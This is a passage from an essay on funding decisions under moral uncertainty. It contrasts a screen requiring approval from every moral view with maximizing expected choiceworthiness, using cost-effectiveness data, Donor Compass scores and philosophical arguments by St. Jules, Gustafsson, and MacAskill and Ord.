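Moral views conflict over a project when the same feature counts for it on one view and against it on another. Human survival counts for a project on the total view and against it on strict suffering-focused views, and both ratings grow more extreme as the expected future gets larger. If both views must approve, the first projects removed are then the ones the favored view ranks highest. The number of projects removed is therefore a poor guide to the value given up.

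The Moral Parliament, a tool built by the research organization Rethink Priorities, shows how differently decision rules respond to the size of a project's benefits. It scores 19 hypothetical projects under various worldviews, which are bundles of moral commitments and attitudes to risk. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety legislation passed. With the default settings and equal representation for every worldview, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does not favor the fund. When the user multiplies the scale of the fund's benefits by ten, many more worldviews favor it strongly, and MEC favors it too. But its rating under a worldview that counts only existing people does not change, and approval voting, which favors projects that many worldviews support, still does not select it.

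Approval voting differs from the robustness screen because it gives no single worldview a veto. Like the screen, though, it is relatively insensitive to how much a supporter stands to gain. The results can illustrate this insensitivity, but they provide little evidence about real projects because Rethink Priorities chose the default scales to give intuitive rankings.

### How unequal interventions are

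The best evidence on how much interventions differ in cost-effectiveness comes from fields where researchers can measure results. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord examined about 100 health interventions in developing countries, using data from the second edition of a World Bank report, *Disease Control Priorities*. The best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median and around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) checks whether the pattern holds in other fields by comparing the average cost-effectiveness of the top 2.5% of interventions with the mean and median of their field.

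| Field | Top 2.5% relative to the mean | Top 2.5% relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (second edition) | 11 times | 52 times |
| Public health in the UK | 15 times | 120 times |
| US social programs with positive results | 16 times | 68 times |
| Reducing greenhouse gas emissions | 8 times | 18 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 20 times | 220 times |
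| Education in the UK | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |

The data look closer to a lognormal distribution than a normal one, except in UK education, where there were few interventions to compare. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so a few values are very large. Lognormal distributions are hard to tell apart from power laws in samples of this size.

These ratios probably overstate the real differences, since interventions often top a list of estimates partly because of errors in their favor. 80,000 Hours judges that the best measurable interventions in an area are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. Including work whose effects nobody can measure in advance might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, though this guess is much more speculative.

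*Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* fits a Pareto distribution to the cost-effectiveness of 93 health interventions from the third edition of the same World Bank report. It finds α = 1.11, which can serve as an exponent in the stylized calculation. A goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value of 0.79, meaning that 79% of random samples from a Pareto distribution would fit one worse than these data do. A lognormal distribution also fits well, so the shape of the tail remains uncertain.

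Errors in the estimates also make the tail look fatter than it is. Simulations reported with the fit suggest that the true exponent is more likely 1.15 if the typical error is about 50%, and could be as high as 1.8 if the typical error is about 100%.

Putting these numbers into the stylized case with two independent rivals gives the following losses on the favored view.

| Assumed distribution of ratings | Loss with two independent rivals |
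|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.11, taking the estimates at face value | 71% |
| Pareto, α = 1.15, after correcting for 50% errors | 70% |
| Pareto, α = 1.8, after correcting for 100% errors | 54% |
| Lognormal, matching the health data's mean and median | about 55% |
| Lognormal, with the top 2.5% at about 7 times the mean | about 40% |

The last row matches the middle of 80,000 Hours' cautious range, and even there the loss is nearly twice the 22% in the normal case. Whether the tail is heavy therefore matters more than its exact shape.

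Harm can also vary widely between projects. Of about 370 US social programs in the 80,000 Hours collection, 19% made people worse off on balance. Their median benefit-cost ratio was −0.8, but the worst 2.5% averaged −140. This suggests that a rival view's objections could also have a heavy tail, although these programs failed by an ordinary measure of costs and benefits and so are not evidence of moral disagreement. A contested project that does extreme harm on the rival view has a large G and a low break-even rate, so excluding it may sacrifice little or no expected choiceworthiness, even if the favored view rates it very highly.

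Nobody appears to have published a measured distribution of cost-effectiveness for AI safety work, though there are estimates for some kinds of project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models of field-building programs for students and professionals, which it presents as a starting point for discussion. In the online discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a participant from the funding platform Manifund pointed to its analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety and said in April 2026 that no others were planned. Another participant noted that AI changes faster than global health, which leaves less time for such evaluations.

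It is unclear whether AI safety projects vary more or less in effectiveness than projects in the measured fields. Narrower fields tend to vary less. Among US criminal justice programs, for example, the top 2.5% were only about three times as good as the mean. But the datasets mostly leave out research and advocacy, which make up much of AI safety work, and this omission understates the spread, according to *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*. Exponents of 1.5 and 3 are therefore reasonable values to try, but nobody has estimated the exponent for AI projects.

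### When others would fund the project anyway

The loss also depends on f, the probability that another funder would pay for a contested project if this funder turned it down. If someone else would have paid, her money makes little difference. Her grant to C is therefore worth 10(1 − f) on the favored view, and the harm that the rival view attributes to it shrinks in the same proportion. If nobody else would fund R, the loss on the favored view is 10(1 − f) − 2, which reaches zero when f is 80%. In expected choiceworthiness with k = 1, C is worth 4.4(1 − f) and R is worth 2.0, so the loss disappears when f is about 55%.

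These changes do not affect the screen's result, because reducing a project's effects does not change their signs. Even if another funder is 90% likely to step in, C is still better than nothing on one view and worse on the other. C would pass only if the other funder were certain to step in, because both ratings would then be zero.

Whether others fund the work varies by project. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* reports that the researchers behind one alignment proposal had received large institutional funding since they first asked for money, which greatly reduced the expected effect of additional grants. Yet a staff member at Open Philanthropy, as one of the largest funders of AI safety was then called, wrote that it declines the vast majority of opportunities it finds. It doesn't have enough money, staff or knowledge to cover every useful activity, so a contested project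 can't count on it for funding.

The funder should also ask how other donors choose projects. If most of them apply the same screen, contested work will be short of money and its best opportunities will remain open, so a donor willing to fund it could achieve an unusual amount by the favored view's standards. If most donors instead follow the favored view, they will already have funded the best contested projects, and she will give up less value by applying the screen.

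### AI work scored under several worldviews

The closest thing to real data on projects C and R comes from the Donor Compass, a tool that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 to help donors divide money among charitable funds. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for five funds under two worldviews. Both count only human beings, including those in the far future, and use the same moral weights. They differ in how they treat unlikely but enormous benefits. The risk-neutral worldview weights them in proportion to their probability, while the upside-skeptical one gives very little weight to the best outcomes in the model's simulations. The last column below applies the screen to the published scores.

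| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score | Result under the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ | Dropped |
| Nuclear risk | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ | Dropped |
| AI risk | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ | Dropped |
| Global health (GiveWell) | 20,024 | 19,796 | Passes |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 | Passes |

Under the risk-neutral worldview, the best excluded fund scores about 10³¹ and the best admitted one about 20,000, so the first measure of forgone value rounds to 100%.

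The loss in expected choiceworthiness depends on which contested fund the donor is considering. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in the risk-neutral worldview and 0.4 in the skeptical one. Both express their scores in human life-years, so k = 1 is the obvious setting, though it is still a stipulation. GiveWell's score is too small to affect the arithmetic. For biosecurity, the break-even rate is (0.6 / 0.4) × (1.12 × 10³¹ / 5.18 × 10²⁹), or about 32, so at k = 1 the screen gives up a very large amount of expected value. For the AI fund, the rate is only about 0.06. At k = 1, MEC would reject that fund too, so the screen loses nothing by excluding it. The donor would need a credence of about 96% in the risk-neutral worldview for the AI fund to be better than doing nothing.

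In the biosecurity case, the screen gives up value even when the donor has low credence in the worldview that favors biosecurity. In the walkthrough's example, the donor gives the skeptical worldview 80% credence and the risk-neutral one only 20%, yet under MEC the whole $10 million still goes to biosecurity.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, the skeptical profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. The weight then drops to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. The profile does not similarly discount the worst outcomes. A fund with rare, enormous benefits and rare, enormous harms can therefore score below zero because the profile removes most of the benefits and keeps the harms. The AI fund's score of −2.71 × 10³¹ reflects how much harm remains in the model after this trimming and is not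 evidence that any moral view opposes AI safety work. The walkthrough also doesn't include a suffering-focused worldview, so it cannot test the objection to human survival.

Another profile in the guide multiplies harmful outcomes by five. If a project will do either good or an equal amount of harm, a risk-neutral evaluator supports it when the chance of harm is below one-half, but under this profile the chance must be below one-sixth. If a donor counts such attitudes to risk as separate views, the screen will exclude many projects on which her moral views agree.

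A worldview that gives the far future no weight can rule out fewer projects than one that gives it a little. At the launch, Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews to set the allocation of its own pooled fund. Five of these, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away. Under such a worldview, possible harm to distant generations is no reason to reject a project. But under a very risk-averse worldview that gives even 1% weight to effects after 500 years, some funds that work on catastrophic risks might be unacceptable, because a chance of permanently harming the long-run future would count so heavily against them.

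Other choices in the model also affect what a donor appears to lose. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* explains that the model converts every outcome, including income gains and reduced animal suffering, into human life-years. This lets the model add up different outcomes, but the exchange rates between them are stipulated. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how the model divides extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift a large part of the allocation. Rethink Priorities said in its *Frequently asked questions* that it was preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, but it had not published it by November 2026.

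In an earlier version of the model, from 2023, the average value of work on existential risk could be positive in one run and negative in the next when the model allowed for a long future, even with 150,000 simulations per run. Rethink Priorities had given AI projects a nontrivial chance of accidentally raising the risk they were meant to lower. Most simulated projects made no difference to whether humanity survived, but a few led to or prevented futures with enormous populations. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations. A funder who applied the screen to the results of a single run could admit a project, then exclude it after another run, without changing her moral views or learning anything new about the project.

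## Judging interventions one at a time or as a package

Excluding project C loses 8 units of value on the favored view and gains 6 on the rival view, so the funder needs an exchange rate between the views to know whether she has lost anything overall. But screening interventions one at a time can also leave her with grants that every view she takes seriously rates below another set she could have afforded, and she can recognize that loss without an exchange rate.

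### Two contested options and a robust one

A simple example comes from a debate about whether donors should split their money among charities. In *Against philanthropic diversification* (JKM, 2022), Jack Malde, who blogs about economics and ethics, argued that anyone who wants to do the most good should give everything to the single best charity, unless the gift is large enough to use up that charity's best opportunities. When the commenter Michael St. Jules raised moral uncertainty, Malde answered that his instinct was to pick one option that "works somewhat well under multiple moral views". St. Jules replied with an example of three options and two moral views, A and B, each with a credence of one-half. The numbers give the value of one unit of money.

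| Option | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (contested) | 4 | −1 |
| Option 2 (contested) | −1 | 4 |
| Option 3 (robust) | 1 | 1 |
| Half in option 1, half in option 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The screen drops options 1 and 2 because each is worse than doing nothing on one view. That leaves option 3. But an even split between options 1 and 2 is better than option 3 on both views.

This result doesn't depend on how the views' units compare. If we multiply view B's numbers by ten, option 3 is worth 10 on that view and the split is worth 15, so the split is still better. The funder's credences don't matter either, as long as she gives some credence to each view. The even split dominates option 3, even though neither contested option does so alone, because every unit of money she moves from option 3 into the split adds half a unit of value on each view.

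### Screening the package

A funder can keep the screen but apply it to packages, approving any package that no listed view rates worse than doing nothing. St. Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, had already argued for judging portfolios this way. If the funder puts a share x of her money into option 1 and the rest into option 2, the package is worth 5x − 1 on view A and 4 − 5x on view B. Neither value is negative when x is between 20% and 80%.

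| Share in option 1 | View A | View B | Result under the package screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 4 | Dropped |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | Passes |
| 40% | 1 | 2 | Passes |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passes |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| 80% | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| 100% | 4 | −1 | Dropped |

Someone who favors view A can now get 3 of the 4 units that option 1 alone would have given her, compared with 1 under the single-item screen. Her loss on that view falls from 75% to 25%. Some of this gain comes from a loss on view B, on which the 80% package is worth nothing and option 3 would have been worth 1. Only splits between 40% and 60% are better than option 3 on both views. A package could also include project C, with R offsetting its harm on the rival view.

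In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, St. Jules thinks consequentialists are rationally required to avoid any portfolio that another one dominates. He also favors portfolios that every plausible view rates above doing nothing, but calls this more of a personal preference. The requirement is enough to rule out option 3, but the 80% limit depends on something like the preference.

He questions whether doing nothing should be the benchmark at all, because consequentialists don't usually see a basic difference between acting and leaving things alone. JKM shows how that benchmark can mislead a donor, using an example from a paper by Greaves and three colleagues. Suppose that without her gift the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Charity A adds 10 either way, while charity B adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who strongly dislikes the thought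 of making little difference may choose A. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10 and B leaves it at 11 or 21, with equal chances, so B offers better prospects to anyone who cares how the world turns out. The uncertainty in this example is factual rather than moral, but both versions of the screen also use doing nothing as their benchmark.

### Two grants in successive years

The same loss can occur when the funder never has a budget to split. Suppose she has one unit of money each year. In the first year she can fund option 1 or option 3, and in the second year option 2 or option 3. Under the single-item screen, she picks option 3 both times, for a total of 2 on each view. Picking the contested option both times would have given a total of 3 on each view. Each choice of option 3 avoids a harm on one view, but together the two choices leave the total a third lower on both views.

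A package screen avoids this only if she treats the two years as one package. In the second year, option 2 is worse than nothing on view A, so it passes only if she also counts the 4 units that the first grant gained on view A. She is then comparing her whole program with never having made a grant.

In the first year she also has to trust that option 2 will turn up. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose she can fall back on option 3 if it doesn't. View B's expected total from the contested plan is then

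−1 + 4q + (1 − q) = 3q

This is more than the 2 it would get from the cautious plan only if q is above two-thirds. View A does better with the contested plan in either case. If the second opportunity is less likely than that, the funder must again weigh one view's gains against the other's losses.

### Gustafsson's argument about plans

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, uses losses of this kind to argue against My Favorite Theory, the rule of following whichever view one finds most likely, and against other rules that avoid comparing value across theories. He doesn't discuss the robustness screen.

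In his main case, a person starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new argument is about to raise her credence in one of them by ε, where ε is less than 0.25, but she doesn't know which one. If the argument favors T1, she will choose between going up, worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and going down, worth 4 on both. If it favors T2, going up will instead be worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. Under My Favorite Theory, she should go up either way, because going up is worth 5 and going down is worth 4 on the theory she then finds more likely.

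Suppose ε is 0.1. If T1 is in fact correct, the chance that the argument will favor it is 0.6, so the plan of always going up has an expected value on T1 of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Always going down is worth 4. The figures for T2 are the same because the case is symmetrical. In general, going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 0.25. She can therefore know before the argument arrives that she will follow the worse plan if she keeps to her rule, whichever theory is correct. Gustafsson proposes that a person should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which she has some credence. Each of these calculations uses only one theory's values, so his objection holds even if the theories have no common scale.

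The stakes in this case depend on which theory the new argument supports, which may seem odd, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate random event sets the stakes. For any ε below one-third, My Favorite Theory then leads to an expected 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is less than the 6 that was available.

Other rules fail in the same way. One picks the option most likely to be right. Another, the Borda rule, scores an option by how many alternatives it beats on each theory and how many beat it. Two more rescale the theories so that the available options have the same range, or the same variance, on each. These rules all fail because, without comparisons of size, the person knows at each choice only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. If her rule then favors the more credible theory and considers only what is still possible at that point, she will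 go up both times.

The screen violates Gustafsson's principle in the two-year example, where it produces a total of 2 on each view when 3 was available. Someone who adopts the screen to avoid comparing theories can therefore still end up with less value by each theory's own standard. The screen doesn't fail in Gustafsson's own case. If doing nothing is worth 0 on both theories, both options pass and the screen gives no guidance. If going down amounts to doing nothing, the screen rules out going up, so the agent follows the better plan.

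She could avoid the loss by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it, a policy called resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that this would make her ignore later moral evidence and would give one moment special authority without justification. The first objection does not apply to the two grants as described, since she learns nothing between them, but it would apply to a real funder who changes her mind about ethics during a ten-year program. The second applies even to the two grants, because in the second year she would be judging option 2 as if she had not yet made a grant.

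### What maximizing expected choiceworthiness chooses

MEC satisfies Gustafsson's principle as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if the funder picked it arbitrarily. The table applies MEC to the two successive grants. Each view has a credence of one-half, and k is the exchange rate that converts view B's units into view A's.

| k in the first year | k in the second year | Options chosen | Total on A | Total on B |
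|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, then 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, then 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, then 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3, then 3 | 2 | 2 |

None of the first three results is worse than another on both views. The fourth is worse than the second on both, and a funder reaches it by changing her exchange rate from the first year to the second. Gustafsson thinks the comparisons that MEC needs are probably arbitrary, but he suggests MEC may be the best approach available because a fixed rate keeps a person's choices consistent in this way.

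However, MEC would not normally recommend the even split of a single budget. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective giving, gives the usual reason. If the first dollar does the most good at one charity, it seems the second should go there too. With constant returns and equal credences, MEC puts everything into option 1 if k is below 1 and everything into option 2 if k is above 1. It permits a mixture only if k is exactly 1, and even then doesn't prefer a mixture to either option alone. JKM said that he would probably be indifferent among option 1, option 2 and any mix of the two, as a rate of 1 implies. St. Jules, who had already said that an exact tie would be an extraordinary coincidence, replied that choosing only option 1 or only option 2 conflicts with JKM's stated wish for an option that works under several views.

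The split therefore proves that option 3 is a mistake at any exchange rate, but not that the split itself is the right choice. At k = 0.5, for instance, option 1 has an expected choiceworthiness of 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the best package that passes (80% in option 1) and 0.75 for option 3. Relative to option 1, the package screen loses 14% of expected choiceworthiness and the single-item screen loses 57%.

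In the comments on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a reader named Nicolas argued that if a person can add up an intervention's effects across the things she cares about, any package that does at least as well as doing nothing must contain at least one intervention that does so by itself. He asked why she wouldn't put all her money into that one. St. Jules replied that hedging matters when she can't add up the effects, for example because she doesn't know how to weigh one species' welfare against another's. Packages are therefore most useful to people who have no way they trust to weigh the effects against each other. Someone who does have one may still want to avoid doing harm by the standards of a view she may be wrong to reject, and in comments on JKM, St. Jules calls the all-or-nothing choice unfair to the losing view.

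### Alignment or a split between two specialties

JKM applied his instinct to AI, saying he would give his whole budget to alignment because it does well on the total view, person-affecting views and suffering-focused views, whereas preventing engineered pandemics arguably does very well only on the total view. He offered this approach as a rule of thumb for finding the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

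St. Jules accepted it as a rule of thumb but described circumstances in which it would fail. First, other work might reduce extinction risk much more cheaply than an additional grant for alignment, especially if that grant went to students who could find money elsewhere. Second, organizations that specialize in preventing vast suffering might reduce the risk of such suffering much more cheaply than alignment groups that don't focus on it. He thought the second condition pretty likely, and in December 2022 he thought the Center on Long-Term Risk was short of money. If both conditions held, splitting the budget between these two kinds of work could be better than spending it on alignment, according to every view JKM took seriously.

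An example with invented numbers shows how large the advantages would have to be. A unit of money spent on alignment is worth 1 on both the total view and a suffering-focused view. The same money is worth 5 and −2 if spent on pandemic prevention, and 0 and 3 if spent on targeted work against vast suffering. A package that puts a quarter of the money into pandemic prevention and the rest into the targeted work is worth 1.25 on the total view and 1.75 on the suffering-focused view, so it beats alignment on both. Pandemic prevention needs at least a fifth of the budget for the package to match alignment on the total view. The package can then beat alignment on the suffering-focused view only if the targeted work is more than 1.75 times as cost-effective as alignment on that view.

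The split must also be at least as good as alignment research on a person-affecting view. If that view is indifferent to the work against vast suffering, the quarter of the budget spent on pandemic prevention must do as much for existing people as the whole budget would have done in alignment. On a suffering-focused view, the split beats alignment research more easily if that research ignores near misses than if it guards against them.

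St. Jules gave no cost-effectiveness estimates for these alternatives, and his claim was conditional. The exchange still shows that someone who chooses alignment because every view supports it has to check whether two specialized projects would serve all those views better.

### Conditions for a better package

The arithmetic assumes that the projects' effects add up. In St. Jules's first example, the even split beats option 3 by half a unit on each view, so it keeps its advantage only if the projects reduce each other's value by less than that. Some projects would interfere badly with each other. If a funder paired extinction prevention with a campaign to keep humanity from settling space, the campaign would destroy much of the value of survival on the total view. Targeted work against vast suffering avoids this conflict, and it may even become more valuable when humanity is more likely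 to survive, because there would be more suffering to prevent.

Uncertain effects can also offset each other. If two projects could each have an effect anywhere from −1 to 2, adding their worst cases gives −2. But if one does well whenever the other does badly, the pair might never do harm. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* notes that a portfolio that passes with the worst assumed about every part will still pass once the connections between the parts' effects are known, and that other portfolios may then pass too.

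Being able to divide money matters less than it seems to. A funder who can make only one grant could toss a coin between options 1 and 2, which has an expected value of 1.5 on each view. The toss would pass the screen beforehand, although the project it selected would be worse than nothing on one view. Many donors also fund mixtures of projects already. JKM gave all his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, and St. Jules calculated that its median grant in late 2022 was about $8,200, so a single year's donation could cover several projects. St. Jules also thought that returns probably diminish quickly for recipients that small. When they do, spreading the money can be better even under MEC.

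The funder must also control both halves of the package, or at least be able to rely on whoever controls the other half. If she funds option 1 and her partner then withdraws, nothing offsets the harm that option 1 does according to view B. If other people's grants also count as part of the package, a newcomer might feel obliged to offset them whatever her own opinion. Suppose a community has put ten units into option 1, leaving view B at −10. Another 2.5 units in option 2 would bring view B back to zero, so she might feel she has to fund option 2. St. Jules thinks this implication would send many more people into work on animals and vast suffering. He doubts that it binds anyone, because he sees no fundamental reason for an individual to decide on behalf of a loosely defined community.

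Finally, suitable offsets have to exist. For two contested options, some mixture passes whenever the product of the two benefits exceeds the product of the two harms (4 × 4 against 1 × 1 in the original example). St. Jules expects good offsets to be common because people who design a project to do well on one view aren't trying to make it as bad as possible on another. He argues that campaigns against factory farming probably prevent more animal suffering per dollar than health charities cause when the people they save eat meat. Sometimes two projects aren't enough. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* gives an illustration in which only a mixture of three, for people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals, is better than nothing for all three groups.

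When the harms are nearly as large as the benefits, a passing mixture leaves little room for error. St. Jules gives a second example with options worth (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). An even split is worth only 0.05 on each view, and the mixture passes only if the share in the first option is between about 48% and 52%. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI safety grants that precisely. The original numbers leave more room for error, though less for beating option 3 than for passing. If option 1's harm on view B were 3 instead of 1, the even split would still pass, but it would be worth only 0.5 on that view, half as much as option 3.

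Some moral views reject offsetting altogether. If a view holds that no later good can make up for breaking a certain rule, it rejects every package containing the violation, just as it rejects the project alone. Strict suffering-focused views are more flexible. They deny that happiness can make up for extreme suffering, but they can accept a project that causes some suffering if another project in the package prevents more suffering of the same kind.

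## Why let large gains on one view outweigh harms on another?

If a funder pays for project C and her rival view is correct, her grant does harm. Under MEC, she should still pay for it whenever the exchange rate is below 2. The fullest argument for weighing the harm this way is in MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). It rests on three premises: that a person's moral beliefs bear on what she ought to do, that the size of the stakes matters as well as the probability, and that uncertainty about morality should be treated like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and Ord defend MEC only where choiceworthiness is comparable across views, so we assume for now that the exchange rates exist.

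### Whether moral beliefs matter

Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral importance, but she finds the opposite view plausible. Suppose the view she favors is true. The two dishes are then equally good, but ordering the foie gras still seems to be a mistake, because the risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and no worse on the other. MacAskill and Ord conclude that some standard for choices must take her moral doubts into account.

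Frank Jackson's case of the three drugs gives a second reason. The doctor can't follow the advice "Prescribe whatever is in fact best" because she can't tell the perfect cure from the fatal drug. In the moral counterpart, a doctor named Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The table shows the total welfare on each view and the average of the two.

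| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is not the best option on either view, so Susan can be certain that it is wrong, in the sense that a better option exists. It is still the sensible choice, since each alternative risks a serious wrong. The robustness screen would not help her choose, because no option is worse than letting both patients die.

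Some philosophers deny that moral beliefs matter in this way. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about other matters, but not on her beliefs about the principles themselves. Brian Weatherson argues that someone who acts according to how confident she is in different moral views cares about doing right as such, when she should care about the people her actions affect. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't. Brian Hedden argues that any rule for moral uncertainty would have to compare value across theories, which he considers impossible.

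In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli agrees with Harman that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident in his moral outlook. But Sepielli thinks people can be mistaken about how probable a moral claim is, just as they can about the chance of an asteroid strike, so confidence alone excuses nobody. MacAskill and Ord add that Weatherson and Harman attack a claim about moral obligation, whereas most defenders of rules like MEC make a claim about rationality, and someone can respond rationally to her uncertainty and still do the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits another reply to Abelard Podgorski. If people whose moral and factual beliefs depend on each other ignore their moral beliefs, they will sometimes choose an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

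Weatherson also offers a counterexample to Dominance. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, but he gives a small probability to the view that appreciating beauty is good for a person anyway. If he gives up nothing by visiting, Dominance implies he should go, but Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking home. MacAskill and Ord reply that Bob does give something up, because he could spend the time on something he enjoys. If two routes home take equally long and only one passes great architecture, they think he should take that one.

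A funder may also be unsure whether to use MEC or the screen, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Weatherson regards this regress as fatal. Sepielli argues that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be better than accounting for less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, rival rules converge on a ranking as a person moves up the levels of uncertainty.

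Externalism would not support the screen even if it were true. If only the correct moral view matters, the rival view's objection to project C is a reason to refuse the grant only if the rival view is correct. Under the screen, the objection blocks the grant even if the rival view is false, so defenders of the screen also need the premise that moral beliefs matter.

### Stakes as well as probability

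MacAskill and Ord describe someone who can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She has 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, in which case not intervening is slightly wrong. She has 49% credence that doing harm is much worse, in which case intervening is gravely wrong. Intervening because the first view is two points more likely seems reckless. Taking the stakes into account favors caution here, and the same reasoning supports choosing project R under MEC when k is above 2.

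Rules that ignore stakes have other defects. Under My Favorite Theory, a person with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival follows utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30% credence, she must follow the rival, even though both versions give the same advice as before. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it can lead her to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the following case from MacAskill and Ord, a person has nearly equal credence in three theories.

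| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 | 33% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 34% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

She starts with A. Two of the three theories rank B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank A′ above C. If she accepts each exchange as it comes, she ends with A′, which is one unit worse than A on all three theories.

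The screen also takes no account of stakes. Peter Singer argues that failing to give to the global poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and Ord point out that a person who doubts this argument should also give some credence to the view that she ought to spend the money on herself, which would make giving slightly wrong. A screen that included that view would rule out the donation, however many lives it might save. MacAskill and Ord instead weigh how much is at stake on each view against how likely the view is to be right. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,400 and judge that a person should pay that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. The stakes are therefore at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a 10% credence in his conclusion is enough to make giving the better choice. They are much less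 sure that a person should pay for a one-in-a-hundred chance, so keeping the money may be appropriate at a credence below 1%.

Under the same weighing, at k = 1, each unit of harm on the rival view subtracts 0.4 from project C's expected choiceworthiness. C's value on that view is −4. C would still be better than R at any value above −10, and better than doing nothing at any value above −15. The harm therefore counts against C but does not automatically rule it out, though a large enough harm would.

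Not everyone accepts that people should hedge between moral views. Ittay Nissan-Rozen offers a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. He traces the failure to the assumption that value can be meaningfully compared across theories. If he is right about the cause, his counterexample is mainly a reason to doubt exchange rates between theories. It gives a funder who has such rates no reason to consider only whether a harm exists and ignore how large it is.

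### The same treatment for facts and morals

People already act on unlikely possibilities when enough is at stake. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and a device that could deflect it for a million dollars. Building the device is obviously right, although it will almost certainly not be needed. MEC applies the same reasoning to moral claims.

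Expected value reasoning can extend to basic moral principles even though each is necessarily true or necessarily false, with no real chance involved, because the same is true of mathematical claims. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7, and a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7 is worth $1 to her. MacAskill and Ord also note that we can divide propositions in many ways, such as into biological and non-biological ones, without needing a new decision theory for each class. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

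Sometimes a person cannot tell whether her uncertainty is empirical or moral. In one example, Sophie is sure that she should not eat a person, meaning a being with a certain moral standing, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter. It would be bizarre if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat.

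The screen puts funders in this position. Suppose a project does 10 units of good but runs software that has a 10% chance of mattering morally, in which case the net result is −20. If the doubt is about what the software experiences, the project's expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on every view, and it passes. If the doubt is about whether such experiences matter, the project's value is −20 on one view, and it fails. With an exchange rate of 1, MEC gives 7 in both cases.

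A defender of the screen could appeal to caution. MacAskill and Ord are open to decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes, provided that people apply the same theory to factual and moral uncertainty. That condition is hard to meet, because the screen rejects any project that even one of the rival moral views doesn't approve. A funder who treated factual uncertainty the same way would reject any project that might backfire, and would fund almost nothing, since most interventions might.

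### When one view takes over

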